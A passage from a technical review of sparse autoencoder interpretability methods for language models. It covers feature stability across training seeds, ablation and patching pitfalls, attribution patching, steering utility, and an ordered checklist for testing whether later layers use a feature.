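Another control is to train the dictionary again from a different random start, as Nelson and colleagues did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by read direction and pairing by write direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

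Many unshared features were still easy to describe, so a clear label does not show that a feature would reappear after retraining. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty shared more features between training runs than TopK dictionaries did.

Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean that a feature is noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This higher figure may be partly due to their smaller dictionaries and to matching features by write direction alone. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never recurred tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many of these unstable ones.

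Yet together these unstable features covered nearly the same subspace in every run. The dictionaries seem to cover the same region but divide it into different features, just as a circle representing the months could be divided into directions in many equally good ways. For such a region, it is safer to report the subspace than any single feature.

Ablation can give a misleading measure of a feature's importance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. In each of five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run. The cause was a single direction along which a few tokens have enormous values. Suppose two features write along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). With a value of 1 each, they add up to (1.6, 0). Together they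 rebuild a large value along the first axis, and their components on the second axis cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves a false −0.6 on the second axis. The damage then comes mostly from the broken cancellation, and another run can learn a different pair.

An L1 penalty discourages this because the penalty is 2 for the pair and 1.6 for one feature along the axis. Adding one to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training also worked, with 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurring in the affected models. This fits with Gerasimov and colleagues' results, since the troublesome features make up only about 1% of the dictionary. The same direction can inflate reconstruction scores. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

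Even perfect agreement between seeds would not rule out composed features such as "happy cat", because every run has the same training loss.

### What each test rules out

| Test | What a pass argues against | What can pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a few features | the concept is scattered over many features | a chance match, or a variable that later layers ignore |
| Same probe on shifted data | the feature depends on the wording of the training texts | a variable that later layers ignore |
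| Comparison with a raw-activation probe | the dictionary adds nothing for detecting the concept | an SAE probe that sees more of the text than its rival |
| Supervised reference dictionary | the SAE lacks features that can edit known attributes | an SAE fitted to one narrow task |
| Same model with random weights | the score reflects only the structure of the input | learned patterns that later layers ignore |
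| Dictionary with frozen random parts | the score comes from dictionary size | features that fit the activations but not the later computation |
| Second training seed | the feature is an accident of the random start | composed features that the loss favours in every run |

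## Testing with interventions in the unchanged model

Researchers test whether later layers respond to a learned feature by changing the activation while the model runs. They can replace it with its full reconstruction, ablate one learned feature, or add a feature where it was inactive. The remaining layers then run with their original weights, and the researchers measure the change in the output or in a later activation.

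### Keeping reconstruction error out of an ablation

Ablating feature $j$ removes its value $f_j$ times its write direction $a_j$. One can remove this from the reconstruction or from the original activation:

$$\hat{x} \;\to\; \hat{x} - f_j a_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \;\to\; x - f_j a_j .$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the first form to compare one feature's effects across texts and the second to test whether a set of features matters for a task. Both are sound because the two runs differ only in the feature or features being tested. Comparing the original $x$ with $\hat{x} - f_j a_j$ is a mistake because it also replaces the activation with its reconstruction.

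If an SAE encodes the happy cat's activation, (1.6, 0.8), with the correct value of 1 for "happy" but only 0.6 for "cat", the reconstruction is (1.2, 0.8). The cat neuron has weights (1, −0.75), as before.

| Activation before | Activation after | Neuron before | Neuron after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction (1.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| original (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
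| original (1.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row includes a reconstruction error of 0.4 in the effect of the cat feature. The first two rows agree only because the neuron responds linearly over this range. If the neuron had an offset of −0.5, the ablation would lower its output by 0.1 starting from the reconstruction and by 0.5 starting from the original.

Starting from the original is closer to the model's normal computation, but the error still contains whatever the SAE missed, so the neuron in the second row still detects 0.4 of a cat. A small effect can mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that the error still carries the concept.

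Setting a feature to zero can also create an activation unlike any that ordinary text produces, if the feature is active on nearly every token. Using the feature's average value, or its value on another text, avoids this.

### Loss recovered, output KL and the sparsity of effects

Researchers have usually judged whole reconstructions by the *loss recovered*. If the model's prediction loss is $L_x$ with its own activations, $L_{\hat x}$ with the reconstructions and $L_0$ with zeros in their place, the score is

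$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\hat x}}{L_0 - L_x}.$$

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a score of 98.2% for its 16-million-feature dictionary, even though using the dictionary's reconstructions in GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. As with Bricken and colleagues, the zero point inflates the score, because a residual stream of zeros is so unusual that it ruins the model's predictions. If the loss were 2 normally and 12 with zeros, a dictionary scoring 98.2% would still raise the loss by 0.18.

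Output KL compares the model's predictions with and without the change, so it doesn't need a zero point. For a single feature, it is informative only if both runs treat the reconstruction error the same way. A few tokens with very large activations can dominate it, as Delisle and Tan found for ablations. Averaging over ordinary text can also hide damage to a specific task, as it did for decoder-preserving SAEs.

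Neither number describes what an ablation changes. The same 2024 paper therefore introduced a measure of how concentrated the effect is. It ablates one feature at a time in GPT-2 small and records the change $\Delta$ in the score of every vocabulary token at 16 positions, starting with the ablated one. At each position it subtracts the median change, because a uniform shift does not affect the probabilities. The effective number of changed scores is

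$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |\Delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \Delta_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ scores change by the same amount and the rest stay put. For learned features this came to 10 to 14% of all the scores, against 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream and about 64% for random vectors. Dictionaries with more active features had more concentrated effects, until L0 reached 512 in a stream of 768 dimensions.

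Even 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens per position, so these effects are only relatively concentrated. The measure also ignores effect size, so a feature that barely affects the output can score as well as an important one. Reconstruction error or an unnatural activation would probably shift many tokens' scores slightly, making an effect look more diffuse than it is. Some variables, such as whether a sentence is a question, should affect many words. The measure is therefore better for comparing dictionaries than for accepting or rejecting a single feature.

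### Predicting the effect from the weights

An ablation is more convincing when it confirms a prediction than when someone explains the result afterwards. Liu and Deng derive such predictions from the weights alone. They compare a feature's read direction with the token embeddings, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for the Polish-surname feature. They also pass its write direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which turns activations into token scores, to see which next tokens the feature should promote. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled".

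Two more predictions concern attention. Each head in the next layer multiplies the activation by a query matrix $W_Q$, which determines what a token looks for, and a key matrix $W_K$, which determines what it offers to later tokens. If feature $i$ is active at one token and feature $j$ at an earlier one, together they add about

$$\frac{(W_Q a_i)\cdot(W_K a_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

to the score that decides how much the first token attends to the second, for feature values of 1 and a head with $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. This partly fills a gap in transcoder circuits, which show what a head carries but not why it attends where it does.

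The token predictions cover a minority of features. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten output tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 SAEs qualify. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last.

To check the output predictions, they ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across two models, on the text where each feature was most active. For each one, they also ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same token and had a write direction of nearly the same length. The median change in the predicted token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and at most about 0.13 for non-semantic features. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs.

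This comparison favors the method. Each semantic feature was at its peak activation, and the matching ignored how active the other feature was, so the ablations probably removed vectors of different sizes. The score was also for a token that only the semantic feature was supposed to promote. Unequal activity might explain much of the elevenfold difference in layer 16 of Llama, but it could hardly explain the more than two-hundredfold difference in layer 40 of Gemma.

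Ablations also supported the predictions about attention. Liu and Deng looked for features predicted to direct almost all of a token's attention to a few targets in some head, and for features predicted to attract a lot of attention. Ablating the first kind changed the predicted attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature, and ablating the second kind changed it 9 to 37 times as much. In the Gemma models, the number of such features rises and falls with a period of two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it, which would explain the pattern.

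These ablations remove what a feature writes, so they cannot show which tokens activate it. Testing the read direction requires changing the input and checking whether the feature's activation changes.

### Features that a probe reads and features that the model uses

Another way to choose features to ablate is to take those whose write directions align best with a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly and decomposed the activation at the prompt's last token with a 16,384-feature SAE.

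Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of the dot product between the write direction and the probe, then ranked them again using gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. They then ablated sets of 16 features, keeping the reconstruction error, and counted how many answers changed.

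| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe direction affects the model, and 16 features account for two-thirds of that effect, but most of these are not among the features most aligned with the probe. Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's output about three times as much as removing the shared features did. It also removed more of the activation, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%, so the size of the intervention cannot explain why the shared features had a larger effect on the model.

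Choosing features by high gradient alone worked no better, changing 5.4% of answers. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an ablation can be a large one. Alignment with the probe was useful when combined with how active each feature is. This combination gave the best set of 16 features, and ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

Selecting the shared features by the same "True" minus "False" difference that the ablation then tested gives them an advantage. With half of the statements used for choosing features and the other half for testing, ablating the shared set still changed more answers than ablating the set that only the probe ranked highly (12.2% versus 8.5%), but the gap was smaller than without the split.

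In a run on 800 statements, the ablation lowered factual accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model honest. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Much of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. The ablation reversed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", but this does not show that they represent truth or deception. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was still "True" or "False", but a model whose reasoning had broken down could pass that check. The small average KL, 0.11, is better evidence that the ablation left the model mostly intact.

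### Whether one feature has one effect

In that experiment, every text had the same two possible answers. Hoang and colleagues tested what happens when the right answer varies, using three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt contains a random series of words and then repeats part of it, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time. In others, the model has to apply a made-up rule or translate a word.

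Each task's feature set contained the features that were active on at least 90% of its examples, between 4 and 78 features depending on the task and the SAE. Ablating the whole set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4 to 82 percentage points. In one task, where the model must learn which words go with which label, ablating nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

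They then ablated the features one at a time in different contexts, recorded the change in every token's score as a vector, and measured how closely the vectors from different contexts aligned. If removing a feature lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only the score of "car" in another, the two vectors are perpendicular. Of 239 features from the four tasks, counted separately for each task and SAE, three had effects that pointed consistently in one direction.

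That makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the word to copy keeps changing. More surprisingly, features chosen for their role in recalling a city's country were hardly more consistent. Of the 10,632 for which Hoang and colleagues had enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction, and about 19% had effects that stayed within a few shared directions. Some of these features may have little to do with countries, since the selection method picked 12,900 of the 65,536 features in the ReLU dictionary.

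These results are a reason for caution about steering, but they don't show that later layers read the features inconsistently. An attention head might read a "copy this" feature the same way each time but copy a different word, and the vectors record only the end of the computation. One could test whether later layers read a feature consistently by applying the same comparison to the next layer's attention patterns or neurons, where Liu and Deng made their attention predictions.

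### Counting causal features

Ablating every feature in a large dictionary is slow, so researchers often use an estimate called *attribution patching*. It multiplies a feature's value by the rate at which the output changes with that value, then averages the size of the result over many texts. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used it to count the features in Gemma 2 2B that affect the output. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 328 passed their threshold, but that count follows from their choice to set the threshold so that 2% of the features would pass.

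What happens to the count when parts of the SAE become meaningless is more informative. Sarkar and Deka kept the threshold fixed and swapped the encoder or the decoder:

| Encoder | Decoder | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | 328 |
| trained | random | 225 |
| trained | trained, but in shuffled order | 170 |
| random | trained | 3,040 |

With a random encoder, the SAE appears to have nine times as many causal features. This is because the slope in the formula depends on where a feature writes, and the value only has to be non-zero. A random encoder activates nearly every feature, so each one whose write direction matters to the model counts as causal, even though it no longer detects anything. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the trained encoder mainly suppresses features. A simpler lesson is that a large effect on the output does not show that a feature stands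 for anything in the text.

Widening the SAE 64-fold multiplied the number of features that ever fire by 15.6 but the number with effects above the threshold by only 4.35. With a threshold a tenth as high, the second number grew 21-fold, so whether wide dictionaries mostly add features with little effect on the model depends heavily on the threshold. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching but only 0.36 with setting features to zero, so they predict the effects of ablation poorly.

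In a toy model with 500 features in 64 dimensions, 50 of them causal, the method recovered none of the causal directions, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 was enough to count as a match. This is worse than chance, since a random direction in 64 dimensions would come that close to at least one of 50 targets about a third of the time. Something in the toy setup probably failed, perhaps because few or no features passed the threshold, so the result does not show that SAEs cannot find causal directions.

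The estimate did much better on a real circuit. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the top-scoring 5% of features included 55 of the 56 that earlier work had identified. When Sarkar and Deka computed the scores on general web text instead, they recovered only 4% of those features. Attribution patching is useful for shortlisting features to ablate if the scores are computed on text that involves the behaviour in question.

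### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Adding a feature to a running model is the usual way to steer it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to see whether dictionaries with clearer features are better for steering. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score. To test steering, they added multiples of a feature's write direction while the model answered a request. Another language model then scored the answer out of 2, based on whether it contained the described concept, followed the request and was fluent.

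The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. The more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and disappeared among dense ones. Some of the correlation may come from the test itself, since a wrong description lowers both scores.

Most features steer badly, so Wang and colleagues next selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its top next token. This at least roughly doubled the average steering score, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. It also reduced the score's correlation with interpretability to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the interval of −0.06 to 0.22 leaves room for a weak relationship. A feature's measured effect is a better guide to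 whether it will steer well than the average interpretability of its dictionary.

Steering a model is a different goal from finding what it reads. A strong intervention can move an activation far outside its normal range, where the later layers' behavior may reveal little about how they process ordinary text.

### Does the model normally read what we changed?

A subtler form of the same worry applies to all interventions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and later layers read only $q$. In ordinary text, $q$ is always 0, while $p$ is 1 for one kind of text and −1 for another. In an intervention called patching, we run the model on the first kind of text and replace all or part of the activation with values from the second.

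| What we copy | Activation afterwards | Change in $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the part along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Only the part along (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | +1 |

Copying everything leaves the output unchanged, as it should. Copying only the part along the first diagonal changes the output, because the intervention turns a difference that has no effect on the later layers into a value of $q$ that ordinary text never produces. The later layers never receive information about which kind of text the model has, even though the change in output makes the diagonal look like the direction that carries it.

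*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, reports a real case in an MLP layer on the indirect-object task. Patching one direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%. Removing the component of that direction that the layer's output weights ignore lowered the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation widened the gap by 8%. They concluded that patching the direction had activated a normally dormant pathway.

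In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when the output responds approximately linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as −1 and +1 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to maximise its effect favours such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the true effect, rather than maximise it, removed most of the excess.

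An ordinary SAE is less exposed to this problem because training on squared error does not favor features with large effects. But searching a dictionary of 65,000 features for the ones with the largest effects reintroduces that bias. The cancelling pairs of features that Delisle and Tan described show that ablation is also vulnerable.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, disputes the idea of a dormant pathway and argues that such effects may be meaningful. An ignored component is not enough reason to reject a direction. Suppose earlier layers do write a variable along (0.71, 0.71), and later layers again read only $q$. Half of the squared length of that write direction lies along $p$, which later layers don't read, but $q$ now changes with the variable in ordinary text, and the model uses it. The two cases differ in whether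 $q$ varies naturally. Patching the whole activation reveals this difference, because here it changes the output as much as patching the direction alone.

The objection is strongest when the evidence comes from adding a feature, and weakest when it comes from ablating a feature where it is naturally active while keeping the activation in its normal range.

### An order of tests for one feature

To find out whether later layers use a feature labelled "refrigeration", it makes sense to start with the tests that can save the most work.

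1. Insert the whole reconstruction on texts where the feature is active. If the model stops predicting words such as "freezer", the SAE has lost something important, and an ablation of one feature will be hard to interpret.
2. Use the weights to write down what the feature should do: which tokens it should promote, which attention heads it should affect, and which neurons in the next layer have weights aligned with its write direction. If nothing stands out, later tests can still find an effect, but they will be exploratory.
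3. Ablate the feature on texts where it occurs naturally, keeping the reconstruction error. Measure the predicted effects and at least one thing that should not change. For comparison, ablate other features that write vectors of the same size at the same tokens.
4. If the effect appears, check whether a more general direction inside the feature causes it, using the same two ablations as for "red square".
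5. Replace the feature's value with its value from a text about something else, and compare the result with patching the whole activation. An effect larger than that of the whole activation calls for a closer look at what the rest of the activation does. The next layer's neurons should also stay within the range they have on ordinary text.
6. Repeat the ablation in contexts with different correct answers. If the changes in token scores point in different directions, check whether the same heads or neurons respond each time before deciding that the feature has no consistent reader.
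7. Add the feature to texts where it is absent, starting at the values it normally takes. If the model talks about refrigeration only at several times those values, the feature may still be useful for steering, but this is not evidence that the model normally reads it.
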